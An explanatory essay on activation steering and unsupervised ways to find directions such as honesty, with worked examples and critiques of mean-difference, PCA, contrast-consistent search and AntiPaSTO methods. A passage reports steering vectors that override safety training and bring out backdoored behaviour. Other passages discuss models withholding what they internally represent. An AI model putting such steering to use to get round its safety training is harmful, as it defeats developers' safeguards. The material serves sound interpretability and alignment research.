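# Steering a language model's internals with unsupervised directions to debug its alignment

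## What a steering direction is, and what it could reveal about alignment

Activation steering changes a large language model's behavior while it runs. The operator takes some of the numbers the model computes between prompt and answer and shifts them along a chosen direction, without changing the model's training or the user's prompt. Researchers have used the technique to change the topic and mood of generated text, to make models refuse more or less often, and to push them toward or away from honesty.

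The technique also interests people who work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what its developers intend. A model's answers may not reflect what it has computed internally, and steering lets an investigator disturb the computation and see whether the answers change. Steering requires a direction, and several methods find one without anybody judging which answers are good. Researchers tend to call all of these methods "unsupervised", although they require quite different things from the person running them.

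### Hidden states and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. To write a reply, it picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats.

A language model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total for each token the residual stream. In the paper's terms, a layer "reads" from the stream by applying a linear map to it and "writes" by adding its result back in. Attention layers carry information from one token's stream to another's. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. It has hundreds of numbers in a small model and can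 have tens of thousands in a large one.

Steering depends on this additive structure. Whatever someone adds to the stream at layer 10 stays there for all later layers unless one of them cancels it. Elhage and colleagues also point out that the individual coordinates have no special status. One could rotate the whole space, and rotate the matrices that read from it and write to it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. So there is no particular reason to expect a concept such as honesty to sit in a single coordinate. Researchers look instead for directions, meaning vectors in the space of hidden states that they take to correspond to a concept or a behaviour. It is often hard to tell whether a given direction really corresponds to its label.

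### Adding a vector

The basic intervention is one line:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the hidden state of a token at some layer, v is the direction, and α is the steering coefficient, a signed number that sets how hard and which way to push h along v. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, write the same step with indices for token and layer, and note that the altered value then affects everything downstream, including later tokens.

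Suppose hidden states had only two numbers. Let h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length 1. The amount of v already present in h is the dot product, 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. With α = 5 the new state is (5, 5), and the amount of v in it is 7. With α = −5 the new state is (−1, −3), and the amount is −3. Now take a second direction at right angles to v, w = (0.8, −0.6). The amount of w in h is 1, and after either push it is still 1. A later layer that read only along w would compute exactly what it computed before. (Real models are messier. Each layer rescales its input before reading it, so a large push along v shrinks everything else in relative terms.)

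Addition is only one way to steer. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) also remove a direction by subtracting h's component along v, which leaves (0.8, −0.6) in the example. In *AntiPaSTO*, Clark (2026) trains an adapter, a small set of extra parameters attached to a frozen model. The adapter alters the layers' weights according to α, which changes how the layers transform their input.

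### From single sentences to concepts

The idea is older than large language models. *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) cites 2013 work on word-vector arithmetic, 2016 work on directions that add a smile to a generated face, and a 2020 system that uses a separate classifier to shift a language model's activations toward a desired attribute.

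The term "steering vector" they take from Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, who asked whether a frozen model could produce any chosen sentence if someone added the right vector to its hidden states. They used the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers. For a target sentence x₁, …, x_T they started from a random vector z and adjusted it by gradient descent, leaving the model's weights untouched, to maximise

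Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, z)

which is the log-probability that the model assigns to the whole sentence when z is present. They then gave the model z and a start-of-text token, let it write, and scored the overlap with the target on BLEU, where 100 is a perfect match. A vector added after the attention step of layer 6 scored 100 when they added it at every token, and 99.8 when they added it only at the first. The same procedure scored 34 at the input embedding and under 7 just before the output. The recovery was also robust: for 63 of 64 sentences from books, all eight random starting points led to a vector that reproduced the sentence perfectly.

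This result is striking, but it shows more about how much information a vector can carry than about concepts, since each vector was fitted to a single sentence. In a second experiment, closer to how steering is used today, Subramani and colleagues separately averaged the vectors of 100 negative and 100 positive restaurant and shop reviews, then added the difference between the averages to the vector of a new review. "The desserts were very bland" became "very tasty" once the multiplier on this difference reached 1.5. Steering from positive to negative was less reliable. At 1.5, "the taste is excellent!" turned into repetitive text about bitterness, and it became "unpleasant" only at 2.

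In December 2022 Burns and colleagues published contrast-consistent search, which uses logical consistency to find a direction for truth but does not steer the model along it. In August 2023 Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition, which dropped the optimisation. They ran the model on two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of hidden states from the other, multiplied the difference by a coefficient and added the result while the model processed a new prompt. With a vector for weddings added at the best layer, over 90% of GPT-2-XL's completions mentioned weddings, against about 2% without it. Other topics gained less, typically 5 to 20% in relevance at a coefficient of 2. Topic and mood are fairly shallow properties of a text, so success in steering them does not guarantee success with honesty. In October 2023 representation engineering applied the approach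 to honesty and other safety-relevant traits.

### Reading a direction and writing to it

A direction can be used to probe a model or to intervene on it, and the two are easy to confuse. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property from the model's hidden states, such as whether a statement is true, without changing the model. Predicting well on new examples shows only that the information is present in the hidden states. An intervention changes the hidden states to test whether the model's behaviour changes too. Zou and colleagues distinguish four kinds of evidence. Prediction shows correlation, and pushing the hidden states along a direction gives evidence of cause. Removing the direction tests whether the behaviour needs it, and putting it back tests whether it is sufficient for the behaviour.

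They also warned that what works for reading may not work for control, and Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*. They asked Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, about 50 invented entities ("What is the capital of Norlandia?") and 50 real ones. From layer 5 onward, a probe told the two groups apart perfectly. A single attention head also separated obscure real entities from common ones, which is evidence that the probe had not merely learned what made-up names look like. A direction built from the average difference between the two groups separated them perfectly as well, but when the researchers added it during generation, the model refused less often and made up more answers. A different detection direction, which they built from the output weights of cautious and confident opening words, cut fabrication from about 70%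 to about 40%.

The cosine between that second direction and the one that produces refusals was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees. In the two-number example, a push of 5 along one would move the reading along the other by only 0.6. Galeone and colleagues tested whether this cosine predicts which behaviours can be steered and found that it does not. They also found a behaviour that a single direction could both identify and change. By default, the model wraps JSON, a data format, in code-block markers. At a coefficient of 3.5, the direction removed the markers on every query, while none of 100 random directions had any effect.

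Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, report a clearer failure of steering. They started from a finding in behavioural economics that people gamble differently after a loss on paper than after one they have settled. From 756 pairs of prompts, they built a direction at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B that distinguished paper from settled outcomes, including on prompts not used to build it. They then steered along this direction while the model chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 francs. The median change was zero at every strength. The mean rose by 12 francs when they steered one way and by 7 when they steered the other, which looks like noise. They tested only one layer and one token position, so steering elsewhere might have had more effect, and only about three quarters of the prompts gave a usable comparison. Still, the probe result alone would have given a misleading picture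 of how the direction affected the model's wagers.

Part of the explanation may be that probes and answers rely on partly separate components. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces which internal components feed a probe and which feed the generated answer. Switching off the components that feed only the answer changed the next token in nearly every case but barely affected the probe's score. The score fell for most concepts when the components that feed only the probe were switched off. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where the shared components mattered more. That is mildly encouraging for honesty steering, though it is far from showing that a truthfulness probe can also be used to steer the model.

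A direction that changes behaviour may still represent something other than what it is named after. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that, in question answering, directions for correctness, safety and social bias arise from differences in how the model spreads probability over its own possible answers. Such a direction has the effect its name suggests when the researcher's labels agree with how those probabilities rank the answers, but the effect can reverse when they conflict. If this is right, some "honesty" directions may partly track which answers the model was already likely to give.

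### What "unsupervised" means

The clearest way to sort the methods is by what a person has to supply.

In supervised steering, people label outputs. In a standard method described by Im and Li, a person decides which answer to each multiple-choice question shows the desired behaviour. The method appends that answer to one copy of the question and the opposite answer to another, then uses the difference in the model's hidden states to get a steering direction.

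For a self-supervised direction, a person only has to name the value. Clark supplies two words, "honest" and "dishonest", and inserts them into 800 pairs of otherwise matching template prompts. The model writes no answers during training, so there are none to label. Turner and colleagues' use of "Love" and "Hate" is also self-supervised. Some human judgement is still needed. Depending on the random seed, Clark's training can end with the positive coefficient meaning honest or dishonest, and a small validation set is needed to determine which. In one experiment, Zou and colleagues used 25 labelled examples to choose the sign and the layer. A direction built from two words also reflects whatever those words evoke in the model, which for "You are honest" could be honesty or something nearer to playing an honest character.

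Unsupervised search finds steering directions without anyone having to name a value first. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, a post from the winter 2024 round of the MATS research programme, describes a method that learns vectors for an early layer by maximising how much they change activations in later layers. A person then reads the steered model's output and tries to work out what each vector does, which takes a good deal of interpretation. The post reports some vectors that override safety training and others that bring out backdoored behaviour, which normally stays hidden until a trigger appears. This kind of search can therefore reveal problems that nobody thought to look for.

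Papers use "unsupervised" for both of these, so a reader has to check the method to know what the word means. Zou and colleagues call their contrasting-prompt procedure "fully unsupervised". Clark describes the method as self-supervised but still calls the direction it learns "unsupervised". The MATS post uses the word for vectors for which nobody named a value. Subramani and colleagues even used it for a sentiment experiment that relied on 100 labelled sentences per class.

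### Debugging with a steered answer

Debugging here means asking a model a question, steering it toward honesty, asking again, and treating a changed answer as a lead to investigate. Zou and colleagues define a truthful model as one that avoids false statements and an honest model as one that states what it internally represents as true, even if that is wrong. For example, a model that has reviewed some code might report no problems, then report a security hole under steering. It may have withheld something the first time. But steering may also have made "yes" more likely whatever the question, or degraded the computation. Subramani and colleagues' experiments show that a vector can itself supply the words of an output, so the reported hole should be checked against the code. An unchanged answer is also weak evidence, because the direction may not affect whatever produces the answer, as seems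 to have happened with Walsh and Barkett's wagers.

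## Extracting a direction from pairs of contrasting prompts

The usual way to find a steering direction is to run a model on pairs of prompts that differ in one trait and subtract one set of hidden states from the other. A small choice in how to combine these differences can rotate the final vector by 45 degrees.

### The procedure

To extract an honesty direction:

1. Write the pairs. The two prompts in a pair are identical except that one contains "You are honest" and the other "You are dishonest". The rest of the text should vary from pair to pair.
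2. Run the model on both prompts and record the hidden state at the last token of each, at one chosen layer.
3. Subtract the dishonest state from the honest one, which gives a difference dᵢ = hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻ for pair i.
4. Combine the differences into a single vector, usually by averaging them.
5. Rescale the vector, often to length 1.
6. Fix the sign, so that a positive coefficient pushes toward honesty.

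The position matters because the hidden state at the word "honest" probably reflects mostly the word itself. The last token is the same in both prompts, so any difference there must have come from earlier text through the attention layers. Marks and Tegmark (2023) saw this problem in *The Geometry of Truth* when they plotted LLaMA-2's hidden states for simple factual statements. True statements separated from false ones at the closing full stop, but at the last word the statements sometimes grouped by that word instead, with those ending in "China" close together.

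Subtraction removes what the two prompts share, and averaging over varied pairs reduces the effect of incidental wording. Neither removes a difference that accompanies "honest" in every pair, such as a more formal tone.

A mean difference has a natural length, since adding it once moves the average dishonest state exactly onto the average honest one. A principal component (explained below) has length 1 by convention, so its length doesn't indicate how strongly to steer. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) addresses this by rescaling a component-based vector to the length of the mean difference.

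To choose the vector's sign, *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, compares the average projections of the positive and negative prompts onto the vector, and flips the vector if the positive average is lower. This amounts to checking which way the mean difference points along the vector. If the two are nearly perpendicular, the sign is close to random.

Researchers often build the pairs from labelled answers instead. For example, both prompts can pose a choice between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars in a week, with one ending in the letter for the impatient answer and the other in the letter for the patient answer. Several of the comparisons below use pairs like this, so their results may not fully apply to prompts like "You are honest".

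### Averages and principal components

Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers, and three pairs of prompts give the differences (2, 0), (1, 1) and (3, −1). The average difference is (2, 0), so the mean-difference vector points along (1, 0).

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. Standard PCA first centres the points by subtracting their average, which here leaves (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (1, −1). These lie on a line at 45 degrees to (1, 0), and that line is the first principal component. Centring removes what all three pairs had in common and leaves only how they differ from one another.

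Without centring, the shared part counts again. With m for the average and n for the number of pairs, the matrix that PCA works on splits in two:

Σ ddᵀ = Σ (d − m)(d − m)ᵀ + n·mmᵀ

In the example, the disagreement term is [2, −2; −2, 2] and the shared term is [12, 0; 0, 0], with semicolons between rows. Their sum is [14, −2; −2, 2], whose top component lies along roughly (0.99, −0.16), about 9 degrees from the mean. The uncentred component therefore stays near the mean when the pairs mostly agree, and moves away from it as they disagree more.

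Implementations differ in how much centring changes the result. *EasySteer* offers two variants. One subtracts each pair's midpoint from both of its hidden states, leaving dᵢ/2 and −dᵢ/2. These average to zero, so centring changes nothing and the example gives 9 degrees. The other runs PCA on the differences and would give 45 degrees if the PCA routine centres its input. Zou and colleagues flip the sign of every other difference before running PCA. With many pairs, the differences then average to nearly zero, so centring removes very little.

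Im and Li compared the methods in theory and then in experiments. They asked which vector v best carries each negative hidden state onto its positive partner, and measured the error as

L(v) = E‖h₊ − h₋ − v‖²

The average minimises the sum of squared distances to a set of points, so the mean difference has the lowest squared error for any set of pairs with finite means. In the example, its average squared error is 4/3, compared with 10/3 for the centred principal component, even when that component is scaled to its best length.

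The theorem is correct but fairly modest. Squared distance treats every direction alike, but later layers may respond strongly to some directions and ignore others, so the vector that best moves the hidden states may not be the one that best changes the answers. Im and Li also point out that if every pair had exactly the same difference, the differences would have no variance and their first principal component would be undefined. This is true of centred PCA, but Im and Li's formula for Zou and colleagues' method omits the alternating signs that the method uses for traits such as honesty. With those signs, PCA would recover the shared direction perfectly.

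Their experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model and labelled multiple-choice pairs for seven behaviours. They steered at layer 13 and chose each method's coefficient on a validation set. The mean difference gave the best accuracy on all seven behaviours in both directions. On refusal, 90% of answers showed the behaviour when they steered toward it, and 20% when they steered away. With PCA of the differences, the figure was 64% in both directions. With a vector from a trained classifier, the figures were 80% and 48%. If the PCA code followed the published formula, some of PCA's deficit may come from the centring.

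Results were more mixed for free-form answers, which GPT-4 rated from 1 to 10. The mean difference won on four behaviours and the classifier on three, sometimes by a wide margin. On corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), the classifier's vector moved the rating by 7.6 points and the mean difference by 2.3. On multiple-choice questions where the model already favoured the desired answer, the mean difference cut the probability of that answer by 53 percentage points for survival instinct and 44 for corrigibility, while the classifier's vector raised it on every behaviour. Im and Li attribute this to the objective, which only concerns moving negative examples and does nothing to protect positive ones. This is a problem for debugging, because if the same thing happens with honesty, steering could make answers that were already honest less so.

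The ranking may not hold outside language models either. *SwordBench* (2026) tested steering on an image encoder. PCA worked best on a benchmark of corrupted images, and Zou and colleagues' method worked best on a benchmark of images with added watermarks.

Averaging can also hide large effects. Differences of (2, 5) and (2, −5) have a mean of (2, 0), which leaves out the larger component of each. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026), which steers a network that generates simulated particle data, makes a similar criticism and uses a criterion that also limits the spread among examples that should not move. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs*, use probability weighting to extract a gender direction without labelled data, and report that steering with it reduces gender bias.

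### Activation addition: a single pair

Turner and colleagues' activation addition uses a single pair of prompts, so it does no averaging. It pads the prompts to the same number of tokens, subtracts their hidden states position by position, and multiplies the difference by a coefficient. It then adds the result at the input of one layer, starting from a chosen position in the user's prompt. The experimenter picks the layer and the coefficient, which is typically below 15, by trial.

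A direction extracted from a single pair of prompts includes incidental effects of their wording, because there are no other pairs to average them out. In several of Turner and colleagues' tests, the wedding vector is the difference between "weddings" and a blank, so it contains everything the word activates in the model. This hardly matters if the goal is to produce text about weddings, but it would matter a great deal for "honest" minus "dishonest", where an investigator wants to know which part of the difference changed an answer.

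The effects on toxicity were fairly small. On prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, steering lowered the toxicity score of OPT, an older 6.7-billion-parameter model, from 0.134 to 0.112. The text also became less fluent (disfluency rose from 8.9 to 13.8) and a little less relevant to the prompt. On LLaMA-3 8B, toxicity fell only from 0.114 to 0.108, with almost no loss of fluency. Turner and colleagues report that the method did better at continuing negative film reviews in a positive tone, where it outperformed competing methods.

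Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that vectors computed from 5 to 30 randomly chosen examples varied widely from one draw to the next. With 200 to 500 examples, repeated draws gave almost the same vector, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. Stability is easy to check, but a stable vector can still point in the wrong direction.

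### How representation engineering reads a concept

Zou and colleagues call their extraction method linear artificial tomography, after brain scanning. It has one template for concepts and another for functions, their term for things a model does, such as being honest or following instructions.

The template asks the model to consider how much of a concept a text contains, and it ends with "The amount of <concept> is". The next token should be an amount, so the last hidden state should reflect the model's estimate. The method then takes differences between the states for different texts, without needing labels for which text contains more of the concept.

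For a function such as honesty, the method pairs each instruction and response with two prompts, one that calls for the function and a reference prompt that does not. It records a hidden state at every token of the response, because the model has to exercise the function each time it produces a token. The instructions and responses can come from a generic dataset that has nothing to do with honesty. Zou and colleagues say that 5 to 128 examples are usually enough, though Braun and colleagues' results suggest that the low end of that range is risky.

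PCA on the differences then yields a "reading vector", and its dot product with a new hidden state gives a score for the trait. Zou and colleagues tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to draw out common misconceptions. Across three Llama 2 chat models, the most probable answer was the true one 32% of the time on average. Choosing answers with a truthfulness reading vector raised this to between 57% and 61%, depending on the examples used to build the vector. This suggests that the models' hidden states often contained better information than their answers showed, but the experiment did not test steering.

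In their experiments, a "contrast vector" gave considerably stronger control. This method runs each new input through the model under both prompts and steers with the resulting difference in activations. The extra runs make it slower, and because the direction changes with every input, an investigator who wants to know what "the honesty direction" does has no single direction to study.

### Contrast-consistent search

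The person who writes a pair of honesty prompts knows which one is the honest one. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wanted to find what a model represents as true without using the right answers. They took yes-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and turned each into two statements, one for each answer. One statement in each pair is true, but the method uses no labels to show which.

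The mean difference is useless here because it mostly reflects one statement ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". Burns and colleagues therefore subtract the average "Yes" state from all the "Yes" states and the average "No" state from all the "No" states, which makes the mean difference zero. They then train a small probe, p = σ(θᵀφ + b), where φ is the normalised hidden state, θ is the direction, and σ maps θᵀφ + b to a number between 0 and 1.

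Without labels, the training has to rely on logic. A statement and its negation should have probabilities that add up to 1, which gives a consistency loss:

L_consistency = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

A probe that always outputs 0.5 satisfies this perfectly and is worthless, so a confidence loss pushes one of the two probabilities toward zero:

L_confidence = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

If the probe outputs 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No", the consistency loss is 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.04, for a total of 0.05. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 give a total of 0.25. The consistency loss is needed because a probe could minimize the confidence loss alone by outputting 0 for both statements, which gives a consistency loss of 1. The total loss is zero for outputs of 1 and 0 and also for 0 and 1, so training can establish that the two sides are opposites but not which side is true. Burns and colleagues measured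 the probe's accuracy on the test questions under both interpretations and kept the higher figure. They also describe a way to choose between the interpretations without labels, using statements joined by "and".

Across ten datasets and five models, the probe averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers, adjusted so that both options were equally frequent, reached 67.2%, and a probe trained on the correct labels reached 83.7%. The averages exclude a sixth model because it had been trained on most of the datasets. The result for UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, is more interesting for alignment. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions in front of the prompt, the model's accuracy dropped from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The hidden states apparently still contained the information even though the answers got worse. The evidence is limited,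 since the misleading prompts had little effect on most of the other models' answers.

### The objection from other features

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the two losses, just as truth can. For example, the property h could be whether the question has an even number of letters. If the probe outputs h for the "Yes" statement and 1 − h for the "No" statement, the probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both losses are zero. They also prove that, for any probe, replacing p with 1 − p on any subset of the questions leaves a symmetrical version of the loss unchanged.

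The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training would find them. Farquhar and colleagues tested what training finds, mainly on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with 50 random starts for each method. They took film reviews and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews' sentiment fell to chance, and many of the contrast-consistent probes instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy. PCA and k-means (a standard clustering method) also detected the added word.

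A less contrived version added the opinion of an expert called Alice, again at random. The unsupervised methods then predicted her opinion and did badly on the review itself. An instruction-tuned model showed an equally clear pattern only when Alice repeated her view emphatically. In another test, the prompt described Alice as giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism, and the model then had to classify new texts. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes matched Alice's answers about companies but did well on everything else. PCA and k-means mostly did not match her answers, so contrast-consistent search was the worst of the three methods in this test. A classifier trained on the correct labels worked well in all the experiments, so the right information was still present.

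Farquhar and colleagues also found that contrast-consistent search and PCA agree more than their accuracies would predict, even though PCA does not use logical consistency. This suggests that the direction found depends mostly on the contrast pairs and little on the special loss used in contrast-consistent search.

One reply is that better constraints might rule out the distractors. Farquhar and colleagues doubt it, because a capable model can also represent what someone else believes, and those beliefs will tend to be consistent too. Another reply, from Burns, is that truth-like features are probably few, so one could list them and pick out the one that represents the model's own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues think there may be a great many, because tracking superstitions and the beliefs of political groups and famous people is so useful for predicting internet text, but neither side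 has counted them. They also acknowledge that the probe in the Alice experiment may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end of the prompt matched the one in Alice's opinion. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) accepts the core of the objection, which is that normalisation removes the most prominent difference between the two halves of a pair, but the next most prominent need not be knowledge.

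Random distractors should matter less when the two prompts in each pair are labeled. If half of the "honest" and "dishonest" pairs contained "Banana" and half "Shed", the words' effect would mostly cancel out in the mean difference. But averaging does not help if "You are honest" consistently evokes an honest character instead of the model's own honesty.

### Steering along a truth direction

Contrast-consistent search trains a probe that contains a direction θ, which anyone can add to a hidden state. Clark, whose own method trains a direction by gradient descent, writes that contrast-consistent search "cannot intervene", which is wrong if taken literally.

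Marks and Tegmark extracted directions from LLaMA-2 using statements about cities paired with their negations, and "larger than" statements paired with "smaller than" ones. They then gave the model two claims about Spanish words, each correctly labelled TRUE or FALSE, and a new claim to label. As the model processed the new claim, they shifted the hidden states at the end of that claim along a direction. They scored the effect of the shift, with 0 meaning no effect and 1 meaning that the model labelled false claims TRUE as confidently as it normally labels true ones, or labelled true claims FALSE as confidently as it normally labels false ones.

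| Source of the direction | Model | Contrast-consistent search: false to true / true to false | Mean difference: false to true / true to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negations | 13B | 0.31 / 0.73 | 0.85 / 0.97 |
| Cities and negations | 70B | 0.55 / 0.96 | 0.81 / 0.95 |
| Larger and smaller than | 13B | 0.08 / 0.17 | 0.26 / 0.53 |
| Larger and smaller than | 70B | 0.57 / 1.02 | 0.66 / 1.03 |

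So contrast-consistent directions can change outputs, sometimes almost completely. Clark is right that the training never checks for this effect, and the mean difference usually had a stronger one. The mean difference also had a stronger effect than logistic regression, an ordinary trained classifier. On the 13B model with city statements alone, the mean difference scored 0.77 and 0.90, while logistic regression scored only 0.13 and 0.19. Marks and Tegmark attribute this gap to the classifier tilting its direction to avoid interference from other features that overlap with truth. The tilt helps it sort statements but moves its direction away from the one the model uses.

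The comparison still depends on labels. The mean difference came from statements labeled true or false, and Marks and Tegmark also used those labels to set the length of the contrast-consistent push. They built another mean-difference direction from text that had nothing to do with facts and differed only in whether the last token was likely or unlikely. On the 13B model, it scored 0.70 and 0.54. Among the Spanish claims, true statements also tended to be probable (the correlation was 0.95 on the 70B model), so a push toward "probable" could be mistaken for a push toward "true".

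### Predicting failure before steering

An investigator would like to know whether a direction is poor before drawing conclusions from its effects. Braun and colleagues looked for warning signs in the pairs. They used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about a different behaviour. For each dataset, they computed a mean difference at layer 13 from 250 labelled examples and added it once. They then used 500 test questions to measure the change in the gap between the model's raw scores (logits) for the answer that shows the behaviour and the answer that does not.

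Steering had the intended effect on average, but it had the opposite effect on about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% for the best dataset to 50% for the worst.

Their main warning sign is disagreement among the differences, which they measure as the cosine between each pair's difference and the final vector. The two-number example has good agreement, with cosines of 1, 0.71 and 0.95. The differences pointed in similar directions in the six datasets that steered best, but were scattered in the six that steered worst, with some at right angles to the vector. Higher agreement went with larger effects and fewer questions where steering pushed the answer the wrong way.

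They also used d′ to measure how well the positive and negative hidden states separate along the line through their averages. d′ is the distance between the averages relative to the spread within each group. If the averages are 1 and −1 and each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups barely overlap. If the standard deviation is 2, d′ is 1 and they overlap heavily. Steering worked better for datasets with better separation.

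The two measures are correlated, but they use the data differently. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) points out that shuffling which positive example goes with which negative one would change the agreement score but not the steering vector. The thesis attributes unreliable steering to behaviours that the model represents in a more complicated way than a single direction can capture. That is plausible, though the same scatter could come from a dataset that mixes several behaviours under one name. The thesis also cites Tan and colleagues, who found that the same datasets tended to be hard to steer in both Llama 2 and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which fits either explanation.

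Braun and colleagues tried seven prompt formats, varying whether the prompt included the answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. No format clearly steered better than the rest, although the cosine similarity between vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86 across formats. Directions at nearly right angles can evidently have similar steering effects, so it would be a mistake to treat any one of them as the model's representation of the behaviour.

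Both checks take little compute and are worth running, but the tests of agreement and separation used only one model and only labelled answers, not instructions such as "You are honest". Good separation also doesn't guarantee that a direction will steer the model as intended. Galeone and colleagues' direction for invented entities separated its two groups perfectly, but adding it made the model fabricate more.

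## Training a direction by gradient descent: the AntiPaSTO method

Averaging and PCA describe how hidden states differ between two kinds of prompt, but neither checks what happens when someone steers the model along the resulting direction. Clark's AntiPaSTO (January 2026, revised in May) steers the model during training, measures which way its hidden states move, and adjusts the intervention by gradient descent. A person names the value to steer with two opposite words. AntiPaSTO did much better than prompting on Clark's main test, but it also changed the answers to many questions unrelated to honesty.

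### Earlier methods that train on labelled answers

Researchers had already trained steering vectors by gradient descent, but with labelled answers. In bidirectional preference optimisation (BiPO), each training question comes with a response that shows the target behaviour and one that shows the opposite. Each training step randomly adds the vector to the hidden states or subtracts it, then adjusts the vector to favour the target response if it was added and the opposite response if it was subtracted. Another parameter controls how far the steered model may drift from the original. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) used BiPO with pairs of relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding responses to make a 70-billion-parameter Llama model either more or less inclined to seek a relationship with its user.

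A related method, reference-free preference steering (RePS), also learns from preferred responses. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) describes RePS as promoting a concept by adding the vector and suppressing the concept by removing the hidden state's component along the vector.

Both methods need a set of responses and a judgement about which kind each one is. Clark wanted to keep the two-way training without needing the responses.

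### Prompts that stop before the answer

Clark's 800 pairs look like "You are honest. What is the capital of France?" and the same text with "dishonest". Clark says the two hidden states at the last token, before the model answers, are about 95% identical. Clark argues that if the model would go on to answer "Paris" to the honest version and "Berlin" to the dishonest one, whatever decides between the answers must be in the remaining 5%.

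This argument is nearly right. It holds for the last layer and the first new token, because the model computes that token's probabilities from the last layer's hidden state alone. At earlier layers, and for every later token, the model can also use information from the word "dishonest" itself through attention. Clark lists among the method's limitations that it does not steer the information later tokens get from earlier ones, and that its effect sometimes seems to fade over a long answer.

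Stopping early avoids tying the training to one particular wording, because the state just before the answer is common to all the answers the model might give.

### The product of two cosines

Clark extracts a reference axis, d_ref, from the differences between the pairs. AntiPaSTO steers with an adapter and uses d_ref only to measure the adapter's effect, whereas a simpler method would steer along d_ref itself.

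During training, the model processes each prompt with the coefficient α set to 0, +1 and −1. Let δ₊ be the change in the hidden state when α goes from 0 to +1, and δ₋ the change when it goes from 0 to −1. The core of the loss is

a = cos(δ₊, d_ref) × cos(δ₋, d_ref)

and training tries to make it as negative as possible.

Suppose the positive setting moves the hidden state mostly along the axis, with a cosine of 0.8, and the negative setting moves it mostly against the axis, with a cosine of −0.6. The product is −0.48, and the training rewards negative products. If the cosines are instead 0.8 and 0.6, the product is +0.48. Both settings then push the hidden state the same way along the axis, so the sign of α makes little difference, and the loss is high.

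The simpler requirement that δ₊ and δ₋ point in opposite directions would allow useless solutions. For example, if d_ref = (1, 0), the shifts (0, 3) and (0, −3) are exactly opposite but perpendicular to d_ref. Both cosines with d_ref are zero, so their product is zero and this solution is not rewarded.

Multiplying the cosines is also why someone has to calibrate the sign on a validation set after training. Cosines of −0.8 and 0.6 also give −0.48, but the positive setting then pushes toward dishonesty. Contrast-consistent search has the same sign ambiguity because it has no labels, but Clark knows which prompt contains "honest" and could have fixed the sign of the first cosine. Leaving the sign free presumably lets each run reach whichever orientation is easier, though a positive cosine during training would not guarantee more honest answers anyway.

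Clark refines this by computing the loss in a subspace of only eight dimensions. Clark chooses dimensions that should differ between honest and dishonest prompts, be reachable by the adapter, and carry information that the middle layers write but neither the later layers nor the output step reads. Clark describes this information as things the model computed and then discarded before the output. The idea is appealing for finding concealed knowledge, but it builds an assumption about where honesty is located into the method.

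Movement outside the subspace lowers the reward. Suppose only the first of two coordinates lies inside the subspace. Shifts of (3, 0) and (−3, 0) give −9 / (3 × 3) = −1, the best possible value. If each shift also moves 4 units in the other coordinate, the numerator stays at −9 but the lengths grow to 5, so the value is −9/25 = −0.36.

Clark also weights each dimension by how reliably the two settings of α separate along it:

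w = √[(μ₊ − μ₋)² / (σ₊² + σ₋² + ε)]

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance at each setting and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With means of 1 and −1 and variances of 0.5, the weight is about 2. With the same means and variances of 8 it is about 0.5, so a noisy dimension counts for a quarter as much.

### Limits on coherence and ordering

Without other constraints, an optimiser could lower this loss by breaking the model. Clark describes runs that pushed the honest and dishonest states far apart along a dimension the model was not using, which improved the loss without usefully changing the answers.

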